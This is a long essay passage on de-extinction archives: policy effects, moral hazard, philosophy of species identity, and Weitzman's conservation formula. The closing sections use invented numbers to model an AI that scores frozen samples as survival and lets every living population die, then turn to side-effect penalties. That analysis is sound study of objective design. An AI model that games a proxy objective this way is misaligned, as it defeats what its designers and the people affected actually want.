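The agencies published their proposal fourteen months before the BioVault agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused it. The broader idea of de-extinction could have influenced the agencies, since Colossal's representatives met Burgum in March 2025. He already knew the company from his time as governor of North Dakota, when a state fund invested $3 million in it. Colossal described those contacts as routine and said it had not asked for money in its call with him. But the administration had been pressing for fewer restrictions on oil and gas since January 2025, and that alone is enough to explain the changes.

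More subtly, the archive may make the changes easier to defend. Evidence might include an internal memo that cites stored cells as a reason to permit a project, or a drop in public opposition after the BioVault was announced. Opposition has not disappeared, and by October 2026 seven lawsuits were challenging the "harm" rule. The plaintiffs include two tribes in Washington State, for whom frozen cells would not replace salmon they can catch. NPR's *Environmental groups sue government to stop a big change* (2026) reports that the tribes blame damaged habitat for most of the loss of salmon in Puget Sound.

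### The moral hazard argument

Economists use "moral hazard" for people's tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the cost. A driver with full insurance may park on a street that an uninsured driver would avoid. The moral hazard argument against archives is that people will put less effort into preventing extinction if they are promised a remedy for it.

Suppose a habitat programme would cut a species' risk of extinction by 20 percentage points, and officials value avoiding the extinction at $100 million. The programme is then worth up to $20 million to them. If officials believe that an archive would restore the lost species with probability q, the most they should pay is:

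maximum worthwhile cost = reduction in risk × value of avoiding the loss × (1 − q)

If officials estimate q at 90%, they will value the programme at only $2 million and cancel it if it costs $10 million. But if q is actually 10%, the programme is worth $18 million and cancelling it is a serious mistake.

The calculation also shows what the argument depends on. If q really were 90%, and restoration brought back everything of value, it would be reasonable to spend less on prevention. Critics therefore need to show that people overestimate q, that a restored population would lack something important, or that those who decide do not bear the loss. The first is likely when officials speak as if the dodo were available to order. The second is true of the regent honeyeater's song and the condor's louse. The third often applies as well, because a developer gets the land now and later generations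 have to live with a failed restoration. (An AI told to preserve life could make the same trade without any of these errors, if its objective gave storage the same score as survival.)

Experiments on climate policy have tested the same mechanism, with conflicting results. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Some participants could choose only whether to support a carbon tax. Others could also choose a "nudge" that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. Support for the tax was lower when the nudge was available, although the nudge would do much less for the climate. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

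Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) found the opposite in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*. More than 650 people in Germany could pay for cuts in carbon emissions with their own money. Those who had first learned about cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere paid more than the others. They seem to have viewed the technology as a threat and wanted to make it unnecessary.

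The nudge was cheap and pleasant, while the particles were frightening. Healthy white wolf pups and free genome data are more like the nudge, so these results give some reason to expect a moral hazard from de-extinction. The first study also suggests that honest information about the limits of de-extinction would reduce that hazard. But neither experiment was about species, and people's choices in a study may differ from how an agency spends its budget.

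The BioVault could provide a better test. Colossal and the Service will not sample every species at once, so researchers could compare spending and habitat decisions for species before and after sampling, using similar species not yet sampled as a control. They would need to account for how the Service sets its priorities, because if it samples the most endangered species first, those species might receive more money anyway, which would hide a moral hazard.

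### Restored species and living ones on the same budget

An archive could also harm living species without changing anyone's attitude, if restored animals later need money that would have gone to living ones. Bennett and colleagues (2017), including Philip Seddon of IUCN's working group on de-extinction, estimated this effect in *Spending limited resources on de-extinction could lead to net biodiversity loss*.

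The researchers chose 11 extinct species from New Zealand and five from the Australian state of New South Wales. Nobody knows what it would cost to look after these species, so for each one the researchers used the cost of conserving a living species with similar needs. They then ran a budgeting procedure that ranks species by expected conservation benefit per dollar and funds them in order until the money runs out. When two species need the same work in the same place, such as trapping rats, the procedure splits the cost between them.

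Even if a sponsor paid to produce the animals, New Zealand's government would have to give up conserving an estimated 31 living species to look after all 11 restored ones, almost three for each species restored.

If a private sponsor also paid for looking after the restored animals, however, some living species would benefit, because work such as trapping rats would help them too. But the sponsor would achieve more by spending the same money directly on living species. In New South Wales, the money needed to look after the five restored species could instead conserve 42 living ones.

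These figures depend on the assumed costs, which are probably too low for a species that nobody has managed before. They also count species equally, but someone who thought that a restored moa would transform New Zealand's forests might accept losing several living species for it. The study does not show that archives are a bad investment, because its costs are for looking after living populations, and a tank of frozen cells costs much less to maintain. The larger expense would come when someone tried to use the cells for what Lamm described, and that spending would compete with the needs of species that had not yet died out.

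### Replies to the moral hazard argument

Colossal's supporters can reply that its money is additional. The government is not paying for the BioVault, and the company's charitable foundation has raised $100 million since late 2024. Investors who want to see a mammoth would probably not have given the same money to protect a freshwater mussel, and Bennett and colleagues' comparison would apply only to money that donors were willing to redirect. The foundation also helps pay for returning living species to the wild, and in August 2026 it expanded its reintroduction fund to seven more species, according to Colossal Biosciences' *Colossal Foundation and Re:wild Expand Flagship Species Reintroduction Fund* (2026).

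The archive will still take up government staff time, because federal biologists will do most of the collecting, and the department has been cutting their numbers. Taking a skin sample from an animal that a biologist has already caught for a survey adds little work, but special trips to find 2,300 species would take time that biologists could otherwise spend on recovery projects.

Archives can also help living populations, as Willa's cells have helped the black-footed ferrets. The Service and Colossal plan to use genome data in federal recovery plans, where it could help managers choose which animals to move or pair. Archives can help in this way only while a living population remains, so an agency that wanted the most from its archive would also have a reason to protect habitat.

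Zoos and other organisations have banked cells and seeds with the Fish and Wildlife Service for decades, and the old definition of "harm" stayed in force for most of that time. Holding an archive evidently does not make a government abandon protection. But the older archives were small and little known, and no Interior Secretary was telling his staff that lost species could be brought back.

The strongest reply is that refusing to take samples saves no habitat. If a forest is going to be cleared, its frogs will die whether or not a biologist has frozen their cells, and once they are dead it is too late to collect any. A biologist who refuses to take samples in protest gives up a small chance of restoration and gains nothing, unless the refusal changes what officials do. This is a good argument for sampling, but it does not justify every claim people make about the samples, and the moral hazard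 comes from those claims.

Officials could limit the danger by agreeing in advance that stored material never counts as survival in a legal decision. The revised rule lets the government leave an area out of critical habitat if doing so will not cause a species' extinction. Novak would not call a species extinct while usable cells from it remained frozen. The department has not proposed to read the law this way, but if it did, banking a species could remove the last legal obstacle to destroying its habitat.

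## Whether a perfect archive would preserve a species

If the law counted banked species as surviving, officials would be relying on cells that in most cases nobody can turn into animals. Better technology would remove that objection. Imagining an archive with no technical faults helps show whether other objections would remain.

In this thought experiment, collectors store every species on Earth, including humans, and lose nothing. The store includes every genetic variant, the gut bacteria, the feather lice and whatever a young honeyeater needs to learn its song. The organisms outside die of old age without leaving offspring, and then nothing is growing, breathing or breeding anywhere. A machine maintains the store and will bring everything back after a thousand years, in good health and in suitable habitat.

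Philosophers disagree about whether plants and animals revived from a perfect archive would belong to the original species. Even if they did, a thousand years without any living members might still be a loss.

### Individuals and kinds

Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever and whenever it exists. Gold is a kind, and the philosopher David Hull pointed out that a kind can have no members for a time. Perhaps the early universe contained no gold atoms, and the first ones formed later.

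Hull and the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued instead that a species is an individual, a single historical thing with a beginning, an end and a place in the world. On this view, a marsh vole is a part of its species, much as a cell is a part of a vole, rather than an example of a type. Ghiselin concluded that an extinct species, like a dead organism, never comes back. Hull imagined wild turkeys giving rise to birds genetically identical to dodos, and said that these would be a second species because they would not descend from the original dodos. Slater and Clatterbuck argue in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction* that neither position rules out restoration.

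If species are kinds in the traditional sense, they exist whether or not they have members, so they do not need a perfect archive to continue existing. The dodo kind exists today and would still exist if somebody burned the whole archive. The archive would preserve only a means of giving kinds new members. Slater and Clatterbuck avoid this result by calling a species extinct when it has no living members, while leaving open whether it could have some later. They compare a synthetic element that physicists make once and that quickly decays. Any atoms made later with the same number of protons would be the same element, but in the meantime it would be misleading to say that the element was still around.

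Members of a species also vary more than samples of gold do. Marsh voles differ genetically, so no fixed list of genes makes an animal a marsh vole. Looser definitions group organisms by whether they could interbreed or by how similar their genes or bodies are. Slater and Clatterbuck find nothing in these definitions that rules out a gap in a species' existence. Voles from before and after the thousand-year gap could have bred together if they had met. A definition based on ecological role is harder to apply, because the role depends on what else lives nearby. A restored dodo's old role might have changed beyond recognition. The perfect archive reduces this difficulty because it would also restore the species that lived nearby.

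*De-extinction and the Conception of Species* (Finkelman, 2018) tests twenty-two definitions of species against three restoration technologies. Finkelman leaves theorists to choose between revising the definitions that conflict with restoration and using such cases to make progress on what a species is.

The view that species are individuals does not settle the matter either. A watchmaker who takes a watch apart and puts it together again returns the same watch. If the watch stopped existing while it was in pieces, some individuals can stop existing and then exist again. If it went on existing as scattered parts, perhaps a species can do the same. Hull also argued that a species must continue without interruption because organisms cannot reproduce at a distance. Slater and Clatterbuck reply that this describes how species normally continue, and that the question is whether a laboratory could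 continue one in another way.

The philosopher Judith Crane is credited with finding a mistake in the reasoning. Even if a species is something capable of evolving, and evolving takes an unbroken series of generations, it doesn't follow that the series can never stop. A car that can run on petrol may have an empty tank, and the stored voles are in roughly the same position.

An extinct species differs from a dead organism in two ways that weaken the comparison. Restoring a species requires only new members, not the return of particular ones. Gunn, an environmental philosopher, noted that a clone of Hitler would not be Hitler, but the clone would still be human. An organism's parts also depend on one another far more closely than a species' members do, so a species might survive an interruption even if no organism could.

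### Gunn's definition and the "non-extinct" reply

Gunn also made an argument that does not depend on a theory of species. *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction* (Odenbaugh, Slater and Lean, 2023) quotes a 1991 passage suggesting that "extinct" may describe a species' future as well as its present. On this meaning, a class that has lost its last member "can never come to have members again". Restoring an extinct species would therefore be impossible by definition, like finding a married bachelor. Martinelli, Oksanen and Siipi (2014), in *De-extinction: a novel and remarkable case of bio-objectification*, conclude that, on this meaning, any organisms a laboratory produced would belong to a new, human-made species.

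Gunn's definition of extinction as permanent does not settle whether a species' numbers can rise again after falling to zero. The philosopher Helena Siipi accepts the definition for the sake of argument and replies that, if the numbers did rise again, people should stop saying that the species had been extinct. Campbell (2017) finds this reply convincing in *On the Authenticity of De-Extinct Organisms, and the Genesis Argument*. Biologists already correct themselves in this way. Nobody had recorded the black-browed babbler, a bird from Borneo, for 170 years, and many presumed it extinct. When a team found one in 2020, biologists stopped calling the species extinct.

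Novak borrowed the term "non-extinct" for a recoverable species from Siipi and Finkelman. It could mean that the species' numbers will rise again, or only that somebody or something could bring it back. Under the first meaning, nobody in year 500 can know whether the marsh vole is extinct, because that depends on whether the timer works. Under the second, the vole is non-extinct for as long as the store is in order, even if no vole ever lives again.

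Gunn's wording favours the second version, because he wrote that an extinct class "can never" have members again, and a species in a perfect archive can. Unless he had some other reason to deny that the restored voles were marsh voles, his definition would count every species in the store as not extinct, which he presumably did not intend.

Odenbaugh and colleagues prefer the paleobiologist Michael Hannah's definition, under which a species goes extinct when its last individual dies. A dormant seed has not died, so a plant that survives only as seeds is not extinct. By the same reasoning, a species that exists only as frozen embryos is not extinct. A species that remains only as skin cells or data is extinct, because its last individual has died.

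All these replies raise the worry that nobody could ever declare a species extinct, because a laboratory might one day revive it. Odenbaugh and colleagues answer that even in the best conditions DNA is unreadable after about 1.5 million years, so some species are certainly gone. That answer fails for a perfect archive, which never decays. On the "could" version, no species in the store would become extinct until the store failed.

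### Whether a gap breaks a lineage

The more substantial dispute is about descent. Odenbaugh and colleagues set out an argument that restoration is impossible because species are historical things:

1. A species can evolve only if its organisms inherit traits.
2. Organisms inherit traits only if causes connect one generation to the next.
3. Anything whose parts have such causal connections is a historical thing, so species are historical things.
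4. Restoration needs members of one species at two times with no causal connection between them.
5. No historical thing can have parts that are disconnected in this way, so restoration is impossible.

The fourth step is the weak one. A baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation is causally connected to its parents even though part of the process happened in a laboratory, and nobody doubts that it is human. The restored voles are also causally connected to the old ones through the samples, since different samples would have produced different voles.

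An animal can depend on a species without descending from it, however. Slater and Clatterbuck imagine engineers who redesign elephants using mammoths as inspiration. The animals' coats would depend on what mammoths looked like, but the animals would not be mammoths' descendants. Requiring some piece of matter to last the whole time is too strict, because no DNA molecule passes intact through a hundred ordinary generations. Two possible requirements lie between these extremes. Each generation might have to grow from some of the living material of the one before, or a series of copying events linking the generations might be enough.

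Frozen seeds meet both conditions. The parents have already reproduced, and the next generation already exists, though it remains as seed for longer than usual. Desert wildflowers can also spend years as seed until a wet winter comes. Slater and Clatterbuck think it overwhelmingly plausible that potatoes regrown from seed a thousand years after a disease had wiped them out would still be potatoes. Davinack and Daniels hold that extinction ends a lineage for good, but they likewise consider recovery from a frozen embryo more like delayed reproduction than rebuilding.

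Frozen body cells are a less clear case. They come directly from members of the old population, so an animal grown from one has living material from its predecessor, but no new individual existed during the gap. Davinack and Daniels accept a direct genealogical connection but leave the boundary between persistence and extinction uncertain. For plants, the difference between storing seeds and storing cells may be small. Russian researchers raised fertile plants of the narrow-leafed campion, an Arctic wildflower, from fruit tissue that had spent 30,000 years in permafrost, and they needed no egg or mother plant.

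The accounts disagree most about a genome printed from data. Davinack and Daniels regard a population made this way as newly assembled from information, not as a continuation of the old one. But cells also assemble new DNA from small molecules, using the old strand as a pattern. Printing from a file adds a stage in which the pattern is not a molecule. If copying is what links parents to offspring, it is hard to say why that stage should break the link. Slater and Clatterbuck mention viruses, which use a host cell's machinery to copy themselves and still count as reproducing.

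Suppose the machine had never received any vole data and printed a vole's genome by chance. A person who thinks of species as kinds would call the animal a marsh vole. On the copying account it would not be one, because nothing about it came from earlier voles. Species are therefore still historical on the copying account, even though stored data can connect later animals to earlier ones.

| What belonging to the old species requires | Seeds or embryos | Body cells | Printed genomes |
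|---|---|---|---|
| The right genes or traits (species as kinds) | yes | yes | yes |
| An unbroken series of organisms | yes, if a dormant seed or embryo is an organism | no | no |
| Living material from the earlier generation | yes | probably | no |
| A series of linked copies | yes | yes | yes |

Some critics object more to human involvement in the process than to the gap. Slater and Clatterbuck reply that many species already need another species' help to reproduce. One parasitic worm grows inside a grasshopper and makes it jump into water, where the worm can lay its eggs. Some crosses between dog breeds would be impossible without a breeder's help, and the puppies are still dogs. This seems right about species membership, but whether a species loses something valuable when it comes to depend on people is a separate question.

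The philosopher Julien Delord thinks that restoration fails under either of two definitions of a species. If a species is a set of organisms that evolution produced, a gap between two of them was never a real extinction, so there is nothing to reverse. If a species is a process of living and reproducing, that process ended, and a cloned animal belongs to the process of the species that bore it. The objection about clones applies to a mammoth carried by an elephant, but not to the perfect archive, because nothing alive outside the store could take the new animals into its own line. The first definition supports the archive, because a species that never went extinct has survived.

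### Whether a pause harms anyone

If genuine marsh voles emerge when the timer runs out, someone might argue that the empty years did no harm because they left no organism worse off. The voles alive at the start lived out their lives. Those that would have been born in the gap never existed, so nothing made them worse off. Those that live afterwards have lives as good as any before.

Part of this argument appears in the debate about whether humans owe it to lost species to bring them back. Campbell's *A case for resurrecting lost species* takes up a point from the philosopher Ronald Sandler about the huia, a New Zealand songbird that collectors, introduced predators and forest loss had wiped out by the early twentieth century. Sandler's point is that nobody can owe justice to the species, which is not an agent, or to individual huia, since none remain. Odenbaugh and colleagues disagree about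 the species, arguing that extinction harms it apart from any harm to its members.

The claim that the first generation loses nothing is doubtful. Many animals spend much of their lives trying to breed, and people would certainly mind if nobody lived after them for a thousand years. A bigger problem is that the argument doesn't depend on restoration. If the timer failed and the store stayed shut forever, the organisms alive at the start would still have lived out their lives and the others would never exist, so by the same reasoning nobody would have been harmed.

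Anyone who accepts a long pause but objects to an endless one must therefore value something besides avoiding harm to individuals. The main theories of why living things matter differ on what that is.

### Experience and the good of organisms

On one common view, only conscious experience is good or bad in itself. Seeds, frozen cells and files experience nothing, so nothing of value happens while they are in storage. If animals' lives are good on the whole, a thousand-year pause in which animals exist only in storage would lose a thousand years of good lives. If Earth would otherwise stay habitable for another 500 million years, that is 0.0002% of the time left for experience, but it still amounts to an enormous number of lives.

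It is uncertain, however, whether restoring a species would be good overall. Opponents of cloning object that it causes needless suffering, as it did for the bucardo kid born with defective lungs. A perfect archive would not produce such animals, but the animals it restored would still face hunger, parasites and predators. Many species have far more young than can survive, and someone who thought that most wild lives contained more pain than pleasure would hope that the species was never restored.

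This view also gives species no importance of their own. If the machine filled the world with contented dogs and left everything else in the store, the only loss would be the pleasure other species would have felt or given. Plants would matter only to the animals that used them. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the view, at least as an account of what conservation is for.

Paul Taylor's *Respect for Nature* (1986) extends moral concern to organisms that feel nothing. Taylor argued that every living thing pursues its own good in its own way, as a tree does when it grows towards light. It can therefore flourish or do badly, whether or not it is conscious, and moral agents should respect it for its own sake. Taylor focused on individual organisms, so in his view a species matters through its members.

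On Taylor's view, it matters what form the archived samples take. A dormant seed is plausibly an organism with a good of its own, since drying or heat can damage it and it would flourish if it grew. An embryo is similar. A skin cell was part of an organism whose life is over, and a data file has no good at all. A thousand-year wait may not harm stored seeds, because a seed that sprouts late can grow into as healthy a plant as one that sprouts early. If the archive holds only data, then for those thousand years nothing of the species exists that deserves respect in Taylor's sense.

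Critics of Taylor point out that a thing can have a good of its own without anyone having a reason to promote it. A cholera bacterium does well in certain conditions, but few people feel obliged to provide them. Taylor's view also offers little guidance about a world with no living organisms, since a duty to respect existing organisms doesn't require anyone to create more.

### Lineages and origins

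The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston argued that a species is a form of life that maintains itself over time by producing new organisms to replace those that die, and that this historical line is more valuable than any of its members. He thought ending the line was worse than killing the animals alive at the time, because it also prevents every later birth. If Rolston is right, the argument that nobody is harmed leaves out the main loss, because individuals are not the only things that count.

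A closed store stops everything that Rolston values in a lineage. No voles are born, none adapt as the mustard and the water fleas did, and no parasite evolves in response to them. Slater and Clatterbuck quote biologists who say that organisms in zoos and gardens can represent a species much as museum specimens do, but must belong to evolving populations to represent it in nature. By that standard, even a perfect archive would hold only samples of a species.

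One objection to treating the archive's pause as a loss is that lineages often pause in nature. If a desert flower's lineage loses nothing while its seeds wait for rain, a longer wait should not matter either. But those seeds lie among active insects and fungi, some die while others last, and the survivors sprout in a changed environment. In the perfect archive every lineage stops together, and a thousand years of evolution do not happen. They could happen later, as long as there is time left, so the pause delays the process and shortens it slightly. A deeper objection is that a lineage has no wants or feelings. Its "defence" of its form may only summarise what many separate organisms do, in which case it is unclear for whom the interruption is bad.

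Robert Elliot's 1982 article *Faking Nature* discusses the promises mining companies sometimes make to restore a landscape after they have dug it up. Elliot argued that people value natural places partly because they came about without human design. A restored place, however exact, came about through planning and machinery, so even a perfect restoration does not give back the full value of what the company destroyed.

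Slater and Clatterbuck make the same point with the Mona Lisa. If fire destroyed it and somebody made a copy that matched it molecule for molecule, visitors could enjoy the copy just as much, but Leonardo would not have painted it. A species that evolved over millions of years without human help may also owe part of its value to its origin. Restored animals might then be just as beautiful as the originals and still lack part of their value.

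In his article on authenticity, Campbell turns this into an argument about species membership. The argument is that organisms owe much of their value to their ancient origins, that restored organisms would not have those origins, and that organisms lacking so much of the original value do not belong to the original species. The last step looks doubtful, since a vole might lose some of its value and still be a vole. Campbell instead disputes the claim that restored organisms would lack ancient origins. He says that an exact copy of a house also embodies the original architect's design. In the same way, a chick inherits a design that natural selection produced, because its body is a copy of that design.

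Campbell imagines a huia that a collector shot and a museum kept. If scientists used her genome to make a new huia, they would have built the bird without designing it, and its beak would still be a product of evolution. Campbell sees no relevant difference between this and ordinary breeding, except that the offspring hatches a century later and needs a great deal of help. Unlike canyons, organisms reproduce and die, and each is already a copy of earlier ones, so being a copy is not a defect in an organism.

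This is a good answer to the charge that restored animals are fakes, but it does not show that everything of historical value returns. An exact copy of the Mona Lisa also embodies Leonardo's design, and Campbell accepts that copies of paintings usually lose much of their value, so something other than design must account for the loss. A copied painting lacks contact with the artist's hand, and the equivalent loss for a species might be continuous life in the wild alongside the species it evolved with. Campbell describes the kokako, a living relative of the huia, as a character in an ancient drama that is still playing. A thousand-year gap, after which people decide when and where each species lives again, would change that drama even if every species returned.

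This may matter less over time. A million years after the timer runs out, the voles will have lived in the wild for a thousand times as long as the store was shut. It would be strange to call them fakes just because their ancestors had once been in a freezer.

### Usefulness to people

If humans are also in the archive, nobody is left to miss the other species. On a view that values those species only for their use to people, their absence then adds nothing to the loss of the people themselves. The case in which some humans remain outside, living on synthetic food, is more interesting.

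These people would certainly lose something, and Campbell's account of the huia illustrates how much. Māori regarded it as the most sacred of New Zealand's animals, and only chiefs of the highest rank wore its feathers. Its loss was a severe blow to the Ngāti Huia, a tribe who looked after much of the forest where it lived. Settlers named roads and schools after it. Campbell argues that bringing the bird back would repair a wrong that earlier generations did to living and future people by destroying something they would have treasured. If he is right, a pause can harm someone after all, such as a New Zealander born in 1950 who never heard a huia and would not be compensated if her great-grandchildren did.

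A perfect archive would also change the purpose of protecting species. Slater and Clatterbuck observe that if anyone could bring species back at will, endangered species laws would only prevent gaps in a species' existence or save the cost of restoring it. Somebody who cared only about usefulness might welcome this and treat species as a renewable resource, stored until there was demand for them. Campbell mentions "managed extinction", in which conservationists with too little money freeze the cells of the species that are easiest to restore and let those species go extinct first.

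Usefulness alone is a vulnerable basis for preserving a species, because people's wants can change or be met in other ways. If recordings and robots satisfied everyone who might have liked a huia, there would be no reason to release the real ones from the archive. Conservationists who appeal to human benefit usually regard it as one reason among several, and the archive example shows what would follow if it were the only one.

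### If nobody ever opens the store

Now suppose that the timer is broken. The store works perfectly and could restore everything, but it never will.

| What matters | Opened after a thousand years | Never opened | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to individuals | no harm, if the first generation loses nothing | the same | no |
| Conscious experience | a tiny share lost | all of it lost | yes, from small to total (reversed if most lives are bad) |
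| Organisms with a good of their own (Taylor) | seeds and embryos wait; files have no good | seeds and embryos never flourish; files still have no good | for seeds and embryos |
| Continuing lines (Rolston) | an interruption | the end of every line | yes |
| Natural origin (Elliot) | some value lost, much regained | all of it lost | partly |
| Use to people still outside | a loss to those alive in the gap | a loss to all later generations | yes, in scale |

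Elliot's row changes only partly, because restoring organisms from the store cannot undo the human decision to empty the world of them. A restored landscape is still better than a mine, and a restored forest is better than one kept only in storage.

The never-opened store also raises a problem for some of the accounts of identity. If "non-extinct" means that restoration is possible, every species in the store survives for as long as the store works, and on Hannah's definition so do those stored as seeds or embryos. They all died out at the start if the word means that restoration will happen. A traditional believer in kinds would say that the kinds exist in either case, as they would without the store. However "non-extinct" is defined, a vole species that survives only in this store has no living voles and never will, and people who want voles preserved would probably not be satisfied.

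In year 500 the contents of the two stores are identical, molecule for molecule, and only the timer differs. On most of these views, an archive is a short interruption if somebody opens it and the end of nearly everything worth preserving if nobody does, so inspecting the samples cannot show which it is.

Small delays can also keep an archive closed forever. Campbell recommends freezing the remains of extinct species now and reviving them only when it becomes affordable, since conservationists have "all the time in the world". He says this is no alternative to preventing extinctions, and for a single lost bird it is sensible advice. But a caretaker of the perfect archive, able to open it in any year, might expect the work to be slightly cheaper the next. Waiting one more year uses up only one part in 500 million of the time left for life on Earth, so the saving would outweigh the delay. The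 same reasoning would apply the year after, and for millions of years after that, so the caretaker may never open the archive despite never deciding to keep it shut permanently.

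## An AI told to preserve life, with storage as an option

A caretaker with a perfect archive might postpone opening it forever because waiting always costs slightly less. An AI system with an ordinary archive and a limited budget could reach a similar result much sooner, when choosing between spending on freezers and spending on forests. Its choice would depend on its objective, and economists have written one down for this kind of decision.

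### Weitzman's Noah's Ark problem

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman published *The Noah's Ark Problem*, a paper about how to spend a fixed conservation budget. He had pointed out in an earlier paper about cranes, *What to Preserve*, that preserving diversity is an ill-defined problem until somebody specifies how to value diversity. His solution was to treat each species as a library and its genes as the books. Related species have many of the same books, and the diversity of a group is the number of different books in all its libraries combined.

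Noah's Ark has room for only some of the libraries. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) quotes Weitzman's explanation that boarding a species stands for any project that improves its chance of survival, such as protecting its habitat. To decide which species to board first, Noah ranks them by this formula:

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is the species' distinctiveness, which might be measured by its distance from its nearest relative. U is its direct value to people, such as the usefulness of goats or the appeal of pandas. ΔP is the increase in its chance of survival if it boards, and C is the cost. Noah starts at the top of the list and works down until the money runs out. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, describe the ranking as an approximate solution to the full problem. They report that applying the approach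 has changed how some conservation money is spent, for example in New Zealand.

Suppose two species have survival chances of 99% and 1%, and the same sum would raise either by one percentage point. Surprisingly, the full solution gives the money to the safer species, as Marginal Revolution explains. If each species has 1,000 genes of its own and both share another 1,000, either project saves an expected 10 of the unshared genes. The shared genes disappear only if both species die out, which has a chance of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.99%. Making the safer species completely safe removes that risk and saves an expected 9.9 shared genes. Raising the other species' chance of survival to 2% only reduces the risk to 0.98%, which saves an expected 0.1 shared genes.

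The best plan therefore gives full protection to some species and minimal protection to the rest, with at most one in between. Courtois and colleagues note that this may not hold if each extra point of safety costs more than the last, as it does for threatened Australian birds that are already close to safe.

The formula has no term for storage, but an agent that used it as an objective could easily prefer storage. If D measures genes, a good set of frozen samples is as distinctive as the living population. If survival means that the genes survive, a reliable freezer can raise ΔP as much as a reliable nature reserve, usually at a much lower cost. U could favour the living animals, since living goats give milk and frozen samples don't, but only if the designer counted U for living animals alone.

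Courtois and colleagues consider the formula better suited to building a gene bank or a zoo than to managing wild species, because it leaves out how species affect one another. In their extended version, protecting one species changes the survival chances of others. If a predator and its prey are about equally valuable, spending money on the prey may do more good, because the predator depends on the prey. This correction makes the formula better for choosing between habitats. Frozen predator cells don't depend on prey, however, so the correction does less to strengthen the case for protecting habitats over freezing cells.

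### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The agent has a budget of 100. Unless it acts, 100 species will die out in the wild. A vault with samples of every species costs 10. Each sample has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, and any sample that doesn't fail can be turned back into a living population. Protecting one species' habitat costs 5 and gives that species a 90% chance of surviving.

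Suppose the objective is the expected number of restorable species, meaning species that are alive or have at least one good sample. With one vault, the score is 95. A second vault costs 10 and raises the score to 99.75, because a species is then lost only if both of its samples fail. If the agent instead spends its remaining 90 on habitats, it can protect 18 species. Each of them goes from a 95% to a 99.5% chance of being restorable, which raises the score only to about 95.8.

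Weitzman's formula also ranks the first vault far ahead. The vault adds 0.95 to each species' chance of survival at a cost of 0.1 per species, or 9.5 per unit of money. Protecting a habitat adds 0.9 at a cost of 5, or 0.18 per unit. Even if U counted only for living animals, it would have to be more than about 50 times D for a habitat to rank higher.

If the objective is the number of living populations, storing samples adds nothing to the score, so the agent protects 20 habitats instead. An expected 18 species survive, and the other 82 die out with no samples stored.

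A designer could combine the two objectives by giving living populations a weight of w and restorable species a weight of 1 − w. Suppose the agent has bought two vaults and is deciding how to spend the next 10. A third vault would add 0.2375 restorable species. Two habitats would add 1.8 living populations and 0.0045 restorable species. The habitats are the better choice if

1.8w + 0.0045(1 − w) > 0.2375(1 − w)

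which is true once w exceeds about 0.11. The table shows the best way to spend the whole budget at different weights.

| Weight on living populations | Vaults | Habitats | Expected living populations | Expected restorable species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | almost 100 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 14 | 12.6 | 99.99 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 16 | 14.4 | 99.8 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 18 | 16.2 | 95.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 18 | 18 |

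Each extra vault adds so little to the score that a weight of only 0.05 is enough to make the agent spend most of its budget on habitats. With a weight of zero, it spends everything on vaults, however large the budget. With 520, it could buy two vaults and protect all 100 habitats, for a score of 99.975. But three vaults alone cost only 30 and score 99.9875. The agent would spend the other 490 on more vaults and let every living population die out.

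### When restoration fails for every sample

The example so far makes vaults look too good because it treats failures as independent. If nobody ever learns to make a working egg from a rhino's skin cell, stored rhino skin cells are useless for that purpose, no matter how many there are.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that restoration will never work for any species. A third vault then adds only about 0.12 restorable species on average. Two habitats add 1.8 species if restoration fails and almost nothing if it works, or about 0.9 on average. The agent now prefers the habitats even if its objective places no separate value on living populations.

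In this example, the chance of a shared failure has the same effect on the score as the weight w. If restoration fails, only living species still count as restorable. Two habitats therefore beat a third vault as long as the chance of shared failure is above about 11%. Better de-extinction technology would reduce that chance, and the agent would move money from habitats to vaults. An agent that underestimated the chance of failure would move the money too early.

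The agent might also fund research to make restoration more likely to work. With a 50% chance of shared failure, its best plan is two vaults and 16 habitats, which scores about 57.1. Suppose a research programme costing 80 would cut that chance to 40%. Two vaults and the research would score about 59.9, so the agent would abandon all 16 habitats to fund the research.

### The case for preserving information

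Some people would not regard an outcome like this as a failure. Yamakawa and Matsuo argue in *Life revolution scenario* that the universal goal of life is the "survival of information". They propose that humans hand control of technology to a society of digital life forms, which they think would pursue this goal better. They would consider the goal achieved if information about humans and the rest of life on Earth reached the future this way.

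Yamakawa and Matsuo start from the tendency of physical things to become disordered. Living systems resist this by repairing and copying themselves, which they can do only if the necessary information survives. Yamakawa and Matsuo admit that this does not prove that information is life's goal. They assume it is, because they see no other promising candidate that is essentially different. They also want a goal that all life can share in order to stop powerful groups from fighting over resources.

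From this they conclude that life on Earth is wasteful, because it stores its information by keeping huge numbers of similar organisms active, whereas digital individuals could lie dormant until needed. The hypothetical AI reaches a similar conclusion when it compares the cost of a vault with that of a habitat.

Yamakawa and Matsuo define survival as information being preserved and then used in the future, so an archive that nobody opens would not qualify. They also want enough individuals to stay active to pass the information on. Because those individuals could be machines, their goal does not require any living voles.

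The weakest step is the claim that there is no other promising candidate. Keeping lineages going is one, and the philosophical reasons for valuing lineages do not depend on how efficiently organisms store information. Even if evolution has favoured whatever preserves information, that does not mean anyone should make preserving information their goal. Whether living populations are wasteful also depends on the goal. A thousand breeding voles use far more resources than are needed to store a vole genome, but those resources are not wasted if part of the goal is for voles to live.

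### Penalties for irreversible change

A designer who suspects that an objective is wrong can add a penalty for side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the example of an agent that would break a vase by taking the shortest route across a room. The designer compares the state of the world with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and subtracts a penalty for the difference:

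total reward = reward for the task − β × difference from the baseline

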